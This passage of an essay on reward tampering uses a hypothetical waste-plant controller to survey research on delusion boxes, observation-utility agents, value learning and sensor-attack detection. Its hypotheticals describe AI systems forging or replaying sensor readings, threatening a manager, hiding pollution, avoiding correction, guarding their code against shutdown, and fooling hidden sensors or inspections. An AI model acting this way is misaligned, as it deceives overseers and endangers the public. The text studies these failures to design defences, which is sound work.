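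The rewriting doesn't settle whether Nozick was right to want more than experience. For a hedonist, U is already a score over experiences, so averaging over everything else leaves it unchanged. Nozick later argued, in 1989, that few parents would wish their children a happy life that depended on deceptions the children would never detect. Parents who wouldn't wish for such a life have a U that differs between two lives with identical experiences, and the rewriting preserves the difference as long as the parents' model includes the deception.

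In the 1989 version, people who enter the machine also forget having done so. Someone in the tank who calculated U′ from memory would conclude that they had probably written the poem. Kosoy notes more generally that an agent whose reward depends on its history may never be able to estimate that reward again if it forgets part of the history. Anyone deciding whether to plug in therefore has to score the whole predicted history, including the decision they would forget.

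## Why would an agent tamper with its sensors, and do observation-utility agents avoid it?

An agent whose goal is simply to get clean readings has a reason to tamper with its sensors whenever faking a good reading is easier or more reliable than getting a real one. A rule over histories can reject a forged reading, because the history includes the command that forged it, but "get clean readings" is also a rule over histories, and it accepts forgeries. Observation-utility agents, which score predicted histories with their current utility function, avoid part of this problem. They generally have no reason to corrupt that function, but many still have a reason to feed it false readings.

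### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent gives it. If the world produces the observation e, the agent receives d(e), where d is the program it chose. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action such as opening a valve. The plant's replay line is a crude delusion box that can play only old recordings.

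Ring and Orseau gave the box to four idealised agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every world a computer program could simulate and gives simpler programs a higher prior probability. No real computer could run these agents exactly, but they show what a perfect planner would do. All four use the same planning rule and differ only in their utility functions and how they weight the future.

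| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Predictor | 1 if it predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
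| Knowledge-seeker | Minus the prior probability of all the worlds that fit the history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

The reward maximiser receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't know at first whether its world contains a box. Let p be the probability it gives to there being one, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Then, for each step,

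- value of using the box ≥ p × 1
- value of not using it ≤ p × r + (1 − p) × 1.

The first line assumes the worst about worlds without a box, where trying to use one might earn nothing. The second assumes the best about them, that honest work there earns full marks. Even on these assumptions, the agent uses the box once p > p × r + 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%. The threshold is 50% for an agent that expects nothing from honest work and about 98% for one that expects 0.98.

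These figures are upper limits, and the agent may well switch sooner. Suppose it expects 0.5 from honest work whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt to use one earns nothing. It then switches once p exceeds 0.5. If a failed attempt loses no reward, any chance of a box is enough to make it switch. The plant's software has a replay line in its world model, so its p is 1, and it gains from replaying whenever honest work would earn less than the maximum.

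The goal-seeker sometimes needs much less confidence to use the box. Suppose its goal is a specific sequence of three observations, which it could fake in three steps but would need ten steps to bring about honestly. Each step of delay halves the value, so faking the sequence is worth at least p × 2⁻³, and bringing it about honestly is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once p is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

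The predictor uses the box because it can easily predict a sequence it wrote itself. Once it judges that a box is more likely than not to exist, it programs a predictable sequence and stops observing the world. The goal-seeker cuts itself off from real observations in a similar way. The reward maximiser needs to fake only its reward and can still observe everything else, so it is the most capable of the three after it starts tampering.

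### An agent that would rather look

The knowledge-seeker's utility is also a function of its history, but the agent cannot easily use the box to raise this utility. Suppose the agent considers eight worlds equally likely, and all of them contain a box. If it plays itself a recording, it learns nothing, so all eight worlds still fit its history and its utility stays at −1. If it looks at the world and each observation rules out half of the remaining worlds, only one is left after three observations. That world had a prior probability of 1/8, so the agent's utility rises to −1/8.

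Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently. The agent could still use the box occasionally. For example, a program that swaps "clean" and "dirty" destroys no information as long as the agent knows about the swap, so a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to avoid it. Dirty water would then read as "clean" and satisfy a designer's rule about clean readings.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. That seems too generous, because its utility function gives no weight to people's health and gives it a reason to do dangerous things if it can't predict the results. At the plant, treatment gives a clean reading 98% of the time, which provides about 0.14 bits of information a day. If the software could also dump an untested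 chemical that had an even chance of triggering the river sensor, doing so would provide a full bit on the first day. A knowledge-seeker would therefore leave the sensor alone and dump the chemical to find out what happens, even though it might poison the river.

The agents behave differently again if the world can rewrite their code. Ring and Orseau consider a case where a reward maximiser either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show zero. If the agent uses the box well, it receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Likewise, once the plant's software has set up a perfect replay, the main threat to its reward is an inspector who might switch it off. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but staying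 intact doesn't by itself achieve its goal.

### Scoring the future with today's evaluator

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed observation-utility maximisers as an alternative to reward maximisers. Both kinds of agent predict histories h for each plan π and choose the plan with the highest average score. They differ in where the score comes from:

- Reward maximiser: Σ P(h | π) × (total reward that arrives in h)
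- Observation-utility agent: Σ P(h | π) × U(h), where U is the utility function it has now.

A reward maximiser predicts its evaluator's future output. An observation-utility agent, as Demski describes it in the post *Stable Pointers to Value II*, instead assesses future plans with its current evaluator. Suppose an employee gets a bonus for every satisfied customer. An employee who wants the bonus would be happy to change the payroll software to increase it, but one who wants satisfied customers would gain nothing from that, because a bigger bonus doesn't make customers more satisfied.

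Suppose the plant's evaluator is a program that outputs 1 for a clean reading and 0 for a dirty one. In a fourth plan, the software rewrites this program to output 1 for every reading, then dumps the waste in the river and leaves the sensor running. Under this plan, the sensor reads clean only 5% of the time.

| Plan | Reward that a reward maximiser predicts | Score from the present evaluator |
|---|---|---|
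| Treat the waste | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rewrite the evaluator and dump in the river | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Dump in the river and replay old readings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dump in the aquifer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A reward maximiser rates rewriting the evaluator and replaying old readings equally, and prefers both to treatment. An observation-utility agent gives the rewriting plan a score of only 0.05, because it uses its current evaluator, which would give the resulting dirty readings a low score. It still prefers the replay to treatment by 0.02, since its current evaluator scores only the readings and the forged ones are perfect. It is also indifferent between treatment and the aquifer plan.

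*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives the example of a system trained to recognise when somebody has built a bridge. If the system judges by its camera, either kind of agent has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the lens. The designers could add training examples that show a television in front of the camera and label them as failures. But they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

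### What "observation-utility" means

Despite the name, Dewey's observation-utility functions take the whole history of interaction as input, including the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues also use the term to mean optimising a reward function over histories. The term describes how an agent scores possible futures, and the designer can still choose a function that penalises particular actions, such as using the replay line or opening the aquifer valve.

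Dewey also showed that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximiser, by the same trick that lets history-dependent rewards make any policy optimal. Even a reward maximiser qualifies, if its U is the total of the numbers received on the reward line. Using an observation-utility agent is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to rewrite the evaluator. U must be calculated directly from the evidence about the water, not simply by adding up the scores that some future evaluator produces.

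*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a general class of utility functions over histories for AIXI-like agents and credits Orseau's earlier framework with hinting at it. The paper also discusses Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. Even if a reward signal could represent any goal, the delusion box would still matter, because an agent that can control the signal can maximise it without achieving the goal.

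### Corrupting the evaluator and corrupting its inputs

Everitt and colleagues separate these two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with its reward function if it inappropriately changes the program that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the function's inputs if it leaves the program alone and gives it false information. One of their examples of the first kind involves a real bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. In an invented example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

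They illustrate both with a game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but they have made a mistake, and the initial reward function favours rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also walk over certain tiles that change how much each object is worth. Everitt and colleagues worked out the best behaviour for three kinds of agent:

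- A reward maximiser changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both.
- An agent that plans with its present reward function, and takes into account that its goal might change, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that plans with its present reward function, and ignores the possibility that its goal might change, neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It ends up collecting diamonds.

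The agent that avoids the user shows that an observation-utility agent can protect its evaluator too well. It would not corrupt a good reward function, but it also won't let anyone repair a bad one. The agent that ignores future changes is easier to correct, but for the same reason it does nothing to protect a good function from accidents.

These results depend on assumptions that could easily fail. One is that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that the function scores what happens in the world but not changes to itself. An agent whose current function rewards having a generous future evaluator would still have a reason to tamper.

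In another version of the game, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. It can visit certain tiles to add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to pictures taped to the camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Planning with the current reward function does not help, because that function doesn't distinguish fake diamonds from real ones.

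The same remedy works for the reward function but fails for the sensor because only the reward function is a program. An agent can keep a copy of today's reward function and run it on any predicted history. The sensor is a physical link between the water and a reading, so the agent cannot run today's sensor on tomorrow's river. It can only predict what tomorrow's sensor will deliver, which in the replay plan is a recording.

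Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward function over full histories can solve the input problem whenever a fixed set of instructions reliably does the task. In the diamond game, the function could award points only if the agent steps up once, walks right and then stops. They admit that this isn't much use, since anyone who could write that function could program the behaviour directly. Designers usually want a function that recognises success and an agent that works out how to achieve it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) develops a different approach, which defines utility over a model that the agent infers from its history.

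A test can easily miss the difference between a good utility function and one that the agent can fool. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, measure misalignment as the average gap between the agent's utility for a history and the designer's utility, itself averaged over the hidden states that might lie behind that history. They average the gap over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. Suppose the designer gives 1 to a day without damage and the agent gives 1 to a clean reading. Without their step of putting both functions on a common scale, the gap is about 0.03 while the software treats the waste and 0.95 once it starts replaying, even though neither utility function has changed. Software that has not yet found the replay line could therefore look well aligned for years.

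### Learning what to value

Designers often can't write down the right utility function, so Dewey also proposed an agent that is uncertain about it. The agent has a probability for each candidate function U and updates these probabilities as its history grows. It chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ P(h | π) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)].

The inner sum averages the candidate functions using the probabilities the agent would have after history h. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to you at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks each location is equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and asking where you are reduces the value by 0.1. If the drone scored every future using its current probabilities, going to either location would be worth 0.5 and asking first would be worth 0.4, so it would never ask. If it uses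 the probabilities it would have after hearing the answer, asking first is worth 0.9.

An agent whose goals depend on what it hears might try to control what it hears. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values when it learns new ones. Its existing values can make it unwilling to learn, or give it a reason to manipulate the learning process. Suppose the plant's software assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that the manager wants the river protected or that the manager just wants cheap disposal. It can achieve a utility of 0.9 if the goal is protection and 1 if the goal is cheap disposal, but a plan that suits one goal has zero utility under the other.

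The software can ask the manager honestly, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. It could also threaten the manager, who would then say "cheap" whatever they really want. If the software believes every answer, it expects the threat to make it certain that the goal is cheapness, so it values the threat at 1 and makes it. If it updates by Bayes' rule and understands what a threat does, it would learn nothing from the answer. It would still be unsure which goal was right, and its best option would be to dump cheaply for an expected value of 0.5, so it asks honestly instead.

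This is a general feature of Bayesian learning. Whatever plan the agent follows, its average future probability for each utility function equals its present one, so it can't plan to persuade itself of a convenient goal. Armstrong finds that the problem has a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. But the agent also needs an accurate model of how people's answers relate to what they want. Everitt and colleagues note that it can't learn this relationship from its own data, because it never observes what people want. The designer has to supply the model. If the designer assumes that managers always answer sincerely, the software will treat even an answer it obtained by threats as sincere.

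*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies a similar idea to reward signals. Its agents treat a reward as evidence about the true utility function, not as a goal in itself. A chess program might not know at first which positions are valuable, and a reward of 1 in a certain position would rule out every candidate function that gives that position a different value. This works if the reward signal is accurate. An agent that sets the signal to 1 and then trusts it will conclude that its present situation is worth 1, even if the river is full of waste. The paper distinguishes the reward that the agent observes from an inner reward that no delusion has altered. The inner reward is better evidence of the true utility function, but the agent doesn't observe it directly.

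*Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading, a word for the direct stimulation of a reward system. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep. The easy problem is that a reward maximiser has an incentive to hack whatever feeds it rewards. Observation-utility agents solve it by scoring the future with their present utility function. The hard problem arises when that function refers to what people want. The designer has to define "how much the human likes this plan" somehow, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. The software that threatens the manager, for example, has an intact utility function and is maximising it.

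One approach to the hard problem, described by Everitt and colleagues, is an agent that follows the instructions it would have received if it had behaved according to a fixed, safe policy. The plant's software would follow the instructions the manager would have given if it had only treated waste and left the manager alone. Threatening the manager can't change what those instructions would have been. But the software may still interrogate the manager by force to find out, since good information about its goal is valuable to it. Demski discusses another design, in which the agent chooses each action based on how much a person would approve of it, without planning ahead to maximise approval overall. This keeps people in the loop, but they have to trust the agent's model of human approval, and the agent has to compete with systems that do plan ahead.

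### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

The delusion box is a problem for an agent that plans to increase its reward. Dewey treated this as part of the definition of a reinforcement learner, but some AI researchers object that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. In a simple version of one common method, policy-gradient training, the system tries an action a after a history h, receives a reward r, and the training program changes the system's parameters by

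learning rate × r × ∇ log π(a | h).

The last factor is the direction that makes *a* more likely after *h*. The training program multiplies this direction by the reward, so a bigger reward moves the parameters further along it. The formula doesn't require the system to represent reward or plan for it.

Suppose the plant's software has been rewarded for treating waste and never tried the replay line during training. Training has strengthened whatever computations led it to treat the waste, which might include something like a goal of getting waste treated. If the software later discovers the replay line, that goal gives the software no reason to use it. A capable system might even avoid the replay to keep its goal from changing, since further training would reward replaying and so weaken its habit of treating waste. As a rough comparison, evolution selected people for reproductive success,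 but few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

This objection is aimed at systems that learn behaviour from reward but don't explicitly search for it. It doesn't apply to a program that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, because reward is that program's target, however it acquired its world model. AIXI works like this, and so does the version of the plant's software that maximises its predicted reward for clean readings.

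A defender of the older worry can reply that training gives no feedback against pursuing reward. A system that pursues reward and correctly models how it is assigned will do at least as well in training as an equally capable system that pursues the intended goal. Designers might avoid this problem by instilling the intended goal before the system learns that it has an evaluator, but researchers disagree about how much the order of training matters in large neural networks. This order is also harder to arrange with language models, because they are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before anyone starts to reward them.

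Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and needs no extra reasoning about how to serve some other goal. It adds that the same considerations support several similar goals, which it groups as "fitness-seeking", so the case for reward-seeking in particular is weaker than it looks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three predictions: that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will leave them with a mix of context-dependent patterns, and that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three can explain behaviour that scores well in training. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the difference matters once a system is in use, and says the original model left out how a system's motives might change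 when it reflects on them.

The objection seems right that nobody can deduce that a system will seize its reward channel just from the fact that it was trained with reward. But the plant can be in danger even if the software running it doesn't seek reward. If the software happens on the replay line during training, the forged readings earn full reward and training makes replaying more likely, whatever the software's goals were before. Uncertainty about those goals also limits Dewey's remedy. A designer who builds an explicit planner can choose its utility function and make sure that it penalises the replay, but one who trains a neural network chooses only the feedback and may not know what goals the finished network has.

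## Can more sensors, tests or "what if we looked?" questions close the gap?

Designers who can't be sure what goals their software has can still improve the evidence they judge it by. They can add sensors, hide some of them, run tests that a replayed recording would fail, or ask what an inspector would find. These measures catch many forgeries, and a sensor in the right place makes damage that would have gone unobserved show up as a bad reading. But each measure relies on an assumption about the plant that the readings can't confirm.

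### Several measures that agree

In the 1950s, some psychologists adopted "convergent operationism", the practice of measuring a variable in several ways, especially when nobody can observe it directly. R. C. Grace argued in 2001 that this corrected the early operationists' mistake of defining a concept by a single operation. *Operationism again*, a reply to Grace, rejects convergent operationism as a theory of meaning but fully agrees with it as advice to experimenters.

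Adding sensors helps when their mistakes are independent, because such mistakes rarely coincide. If each of three river sensors misses 5% of spills, and they fail independently, all three miss the same spill only once in 8,000. But that figure doesn't apply to software that searches for plans with three clean readings, because the search doesn't rely on the sensors failing by chance. If all three sensors send their data through one cable, the software can forge all the readings there, and the second and third sensors add almost no protection.

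### Outvoting the forgeries

If the software can reach only some of the sensors, the honest ones may outvote the rest. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many forgeries an observer can tolerate. In their model,

x(t + 1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t),

where x is the hidden state, A describes how it changes, C describes how the sensors respond to it, and e is whatever the attacker adds to the readings y. For an honest sensor e is zero, and for a forged one it can be any number.

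Suppose three sensors each report the pollution in the river, which is really 5.

| Sensors forged | Readings | Levels that fit if at most one is forged | Levels that fit if at most two are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One | 5, 5, 2 | 5 | 5 or 2 |
| Two | 5, 2, 2 | 2 | 5 or 2 |

An observer who assumes at most one forgery gets the first two rows right but is confidently wrong about the third. Allowing for two forgeries avoids that mistake, but the observer can then no longer determine the answer in the second row.

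In general, an observer can correct q forgeries if and only if, for every pair of states, more than 2q sensors have unforged readings that would differ at some point. If only 2q sensors differ between two states, an attacker can forge half of them in the first state to match the second. The readings are then exactly what they would be if the second state were real and the attacker had forged the other half. The observer can therefore correct the forgeries only if fewer than half of all the sensors are forged. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind reach this maximum, which is one forgery among three sensors and two among five.

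The proof assumes that the observer knows A and C exactly, that honest sensors have no noise and that the attacker never moves to a different set of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. This seems reasonable for an outsider, such as the man who hacked a sewage system in Queensland in 2000 and released a million litres of sewage. But the plant's own software doesn't need to break in, because the engineers have already connected it to the sensors. Unless they also put some sensors on separate lines that it can't access, they have no reason to assume that it can forge the readings of only a minority of sensors.

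The same condition applies to groundwater. If a tenth of the groundwater pollution seeps into the river each day, as in the earlier example, it affects all three river sensors and the observer can correct one forgery. With no seepage, the observer can't infer the groundwater pollution from the river sensors even if no reading is forged. "Almost all systems" meet the condition, but some of them do so only in theory. Seepage of one part in a billion is enough to meet it, yet any real sensor's noise would drown out the signal.

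### When most of the sensors may be false

If half or more of the sensors may be false, an observer can still list the possibilities. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, gives an example that fits a cart moving at a constant speed. The first sensor reports the cart's position plus twice its speed, the second its position, and the third its position plus its speed. The cart starts at position 1 with speed 2, and the attacker adds 2 to the first sensor's readings and 3 to the second's. Two consecutive readings from any one sensor are enough to calculate a position and a speed. The first sensor alone gives a starting position of 3, the second gives 4, and the third gives 1. The list includes the true position, as Liu proves it must when the unattacked sensors are enough to determine the state, but an observer can't tell from the readings which entry is correct.

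In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) suggest acting safely for every state on the list. Suppose there is a wall at position 6 and the list includes a cart at 4, which would hit the wall in one step. The controller has to brake, even if the real cart is at 1 and has plenty of room. This caution is reasonable when the list is short. But if the trustworthy sensors cannot determine the state, the list can be infinite. For an aquifer that no sensor reaches, the list includes every level of pollution, and no action the software can take is safe for all of them.

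### Sensors the software doesn't know about

Engineers could install a second river sensor and keep it out of the software's world model. Forging that sensor too would take extra effort without raising a plan's score, so the software will probably leave it alone. It then reads dirty, and the engineers find out. A hidden sensor in a well would expose the aquifer plan in the same way. This is an audit, not a constraint on predicted observations, because the software doesn't predict the hidden sensors' readings. If the first dirty reading comes from the real well, the audit comes too late for the people who drink from it.

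A post from the Alignment Research Center describes how hidden sensors could fail, but claims only that these failures are possible. It considers a program that predicts sensor readings and must also answer people's questions about what is actually happening. People check its answers against sensors it was never asked to predict, hoping this will make it answer truthfully. But the program may learn to predict the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and then give the answer a person would infer from those readings. It might detect a hidden sensor directly or infer its location from where people have tended to put sensors in the past. It doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can answer as if one does.

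A trick aimed at one sensor can accidentally fool another. If the software pumps fresh water into the river just above the known sensor, a hidden sensor a few metres downstream will read clean too. Hidden sensors also become less useful with repeated use. Suppose the engineers retrain the software whenever the hidden sensor exposes a forgery, and keep the first version that passes. That version may be honest or may fool both sensors, and each earlier failure is evidence that their training tends to produce software that fakes clean readings.

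### Random signals

Suppose inspectors flip a coin every hour and, if it lands heads, release a harmless dye that the river sensor can detect. A live sensor shows the pattern of the last 20 flips. A recording matches that pattern by chance about once in a million times. If the inspectors' record of the flips counts as an observation, treatment and the simple replay plan have almost completely different observation laws, and a rule over observations can tell them apart.

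Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this kind of test for control systems in 2009. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, compare the random signal to a nonce, a random number that computers exchange to prove that a message is fresh. They mention the Stuxnet malware, which hid its attack on centrifuges at uranium enrichment plants in Iran partly by replaying old readings. The random signal disturbs the process it is testing. In their simulations of four connected water tanks, stronger signals exposed more replays but made the water levels harder to control.

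Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. They added small random movements to the robot's commands, used a learned model to predict how the camera's pictures should change, and compared the prediction with the pictures that arrived. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with no earlier false alarm, typically in 1.23 seconds. Without the random movements, it caught none. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 replays, but in none when a detection made it stop.

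The detector also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs that had no replay. If one run in a hundred involved a replay, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be false, and the operators might start to ignore them.

All of this depends on keeping the signal secret from whoever is tampering. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume an outside attacker who can replace the pictures but cannot see the random movements. At the plant, the software that runs the valves may be doing the tampering, so the inspectors need a dye pump that the software can't monitor. They also have to keep the software from accessing the live feed. Otherwise, it could subtract the pollution from the readings and leave the dye in, much as Pasqualetti and colleagues showed for linear systems.

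Weerakkody and colleagues propose a further defence against attackers who know the system this well. Engineers attach an extra process with its own sensors, and the way it depends on the original process keeps changing at random. In simulation, an attacker who knew only the range of possible changes was easy to catch, but one who knew the actual changes could shift the water levels significantly and stay perfectly hidden.

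Dye in the river doesn't expose the aquifer plan, because it flows past the sensor the same way whether or not the aquifer valve is open. But if inspectors dye the waste before the software disposes of it, and the dye never appears at the treatment works' outlet, the waste must have gone somewhere else. This could catch the aquifer plan without a sensor in the aquifer, provided that the outlet sensor gives true readings and treatment doesn't remove the dye.

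### What would an inspector see?

A designer could also write a rule about a test that nobody runs, requiring that if an inspector drilled a well and tested the water, the sample would very probably be clean. The software can predict the result without drilling if its world model includes the aquifer. The aquifer plan fails this rule, as it should, even though it has the same observation law as treatment.

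Predicting what an extra sensor would show is difficult in practice. Engineers could install sensors in random places and train a program to predict a reading from a description of the sensor. But as the Alignment Research Center points out, every description in the training data belongs to a sensor that existed. Given a description of one that doesn't exist, a well-informed program might treat it as a sign that somebody has put something odd in the data. The Center also considers an AI system that finds and tampers with every sensor in the area. A prediction that an extra sensor would show nothing wrong could then be correct, because the system would have tampered with that one too.

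Philosophers had met this problem when discussing dispositions such as fragility and solubility. On the traditional view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Carnap, a vase is fragile only if it would crack or shatter if dropped. The "would" improves on the plain "if … then" that made Carnap's burnt match soluble, because it covers what would have happened in a test that never took place. Many philosophers went further and treated the conditional as a full analysis, so that a thing has the disposition if and only if it would respond to the test.

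In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the "electro-fink", that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes it live. "If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is true, but the wire is dead. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes the opposite case, in which the conditional is false of a live wire because the machine makes the wire dead on contact. Philosophers call dispositions like these finkish. According to *Minkish dispositions*, David Lewis considered the simple conditional analysis "decisively refuted".

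Both cases could arise at the plant. Suppose the software watches for drilling rigs and floods the ground around any new well with clean water. The inspector's sample would be clean, so the plan would satisfy the rule even though the aquifer is poisoned. In the opposite case, the drill breaks through a layer of clay and lets waste from the surface into clean groundwater. The sample would be dirty, so the plan would fail the rule even though it had done no harm. Lewis adds in *Finkish Dispositions* that an encounter between an observer and a thing might change either or both. For example, software could satisfy the rule by bribing the inspector, without touching the water.

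### Volkswagen's emissions software

The software in some Volkswagen diesel cars was a real fink. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, it detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported that more than 480,000 cars were affected.

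"If an official tested this car in the laboratory, it would meet the standard" was true of these cars even while they were polluting the road. It was also the claim that the tests checked. Regulators could have tested every car as often as they liked without learning anything from the results, as long as the software recognised the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, where the software had nothing to recognise. (AI models that suspect a test create a similar difficulty.)

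The obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary operation, which is harder with a capable planner than with a car's software. Volkswagen's software only had to recognise a standard test procedure. The plant's software could look for any difference between an inspection and a normal day, and if it found none, it could treat every visitor as a possible inspector.

Lewis tried to repair the analysis of dispositions. On his version, roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would make it break if somebody struck it and it kept that property for long enough. This handles Lewis's example, described in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, of a sorcerer who toughens the glass just before the blow. Alexander Bird replied that a poison remains poisonous, and keeps the properties that make it so, even if a doctor gives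 an antidote that stops it from killing someone who has swallowed it. The equivalent at the plant is a bad sample that someone swaps on its way to the laboratory.

A designer could copy Lewis's repair by requiring that the sample would be clean if the inspector tested the water *and the test left the water, the sample and the inspector as they were*. This rule is much better, but it is now a latent-state specification because the added words describe the condition of the water, not the sensor readings.

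### Searching for a revealing experiment

Inspectors who don't know what to test could ask another AI system to design an experiment that would expose any tampering. The Alignment Research Center objects that the experiment itself might cause the tampering. If some sequence of actions can produce alarming evidence in a plant that hadn't been tampered with, that evidence doesn't prove there was tampering before the experiment.

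The inspectors could try to avoid this problem by counting only short experiments, on the assumption that fabricating evidence takes longer than revealing what is already there. But suppose that tampering which takes an AI system 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Tampering that takes 200 steps can then be exposed in 10, which is short enough to count. Tampering that takes 2,100 steps needs 200 to expose. Somebody could fabricate evidence in an untouched plant in little more than 100 steps, so the most thoroughly corrupted plant would look safer than the untouched one.

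Another approach is to examine similar plans. If the software replays last year's readings, an inspector can ask what would happen if it played a different file, such as a recording of birdsong. The predicted readings would be absurd, which shows that the sensor line is playing a file. This method works if small changes to a plan make hidden tampering visible, but they may not. In one of the Center's examples, an AI system commits in advance to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its own power if it departs from them. Any change to the plan then leads to no tampering, so examining similar plans doesn't expose the tampering in the original.

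### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation takes a less direct route. Instead of listing harms, the designer penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. If Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal i after taking action a, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|,

added up over the goals. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this penalty. Smashing a vase is costly because it changes what the agent could achieve on any goal that involves the vase. The designer doesn't have to think of vases in advance, as long as some of the goals depend on them.

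Alexander Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* first defined the auxiliary goals over histories of actions and observations. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, defined them over states of the environment instead. The choice matters a great deal at the plant. The invented figures below show how well the software could do on three goals over the next week.

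| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After dumping in the aquifer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| See seven clean readings in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| See at least one dirty reading | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Have clean groundwater | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The software can always get clean readings from the replay line and dirty ones by dumping in the river, whether or not it poisons the aquifer, so adding more goals about readings would not help. A goal about histories can also penalize the command that opens the aquifer valve, but the penalty would be the same if the valve led to a sealed tank. Only the third goal depends on the damage itself, and it is a goal about a hidden state.

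The method does better against some kinds of tampering. The penalty is large if the software has to build a replay line, because the line lets it reach many new readings and the penalty counts gains as well as losses. The penalty would also be large for permanently destroying a sensor. But if the replay line already exists, using it for a day changes almost nothing about what the software could do tomorrow, so the penalty is small.

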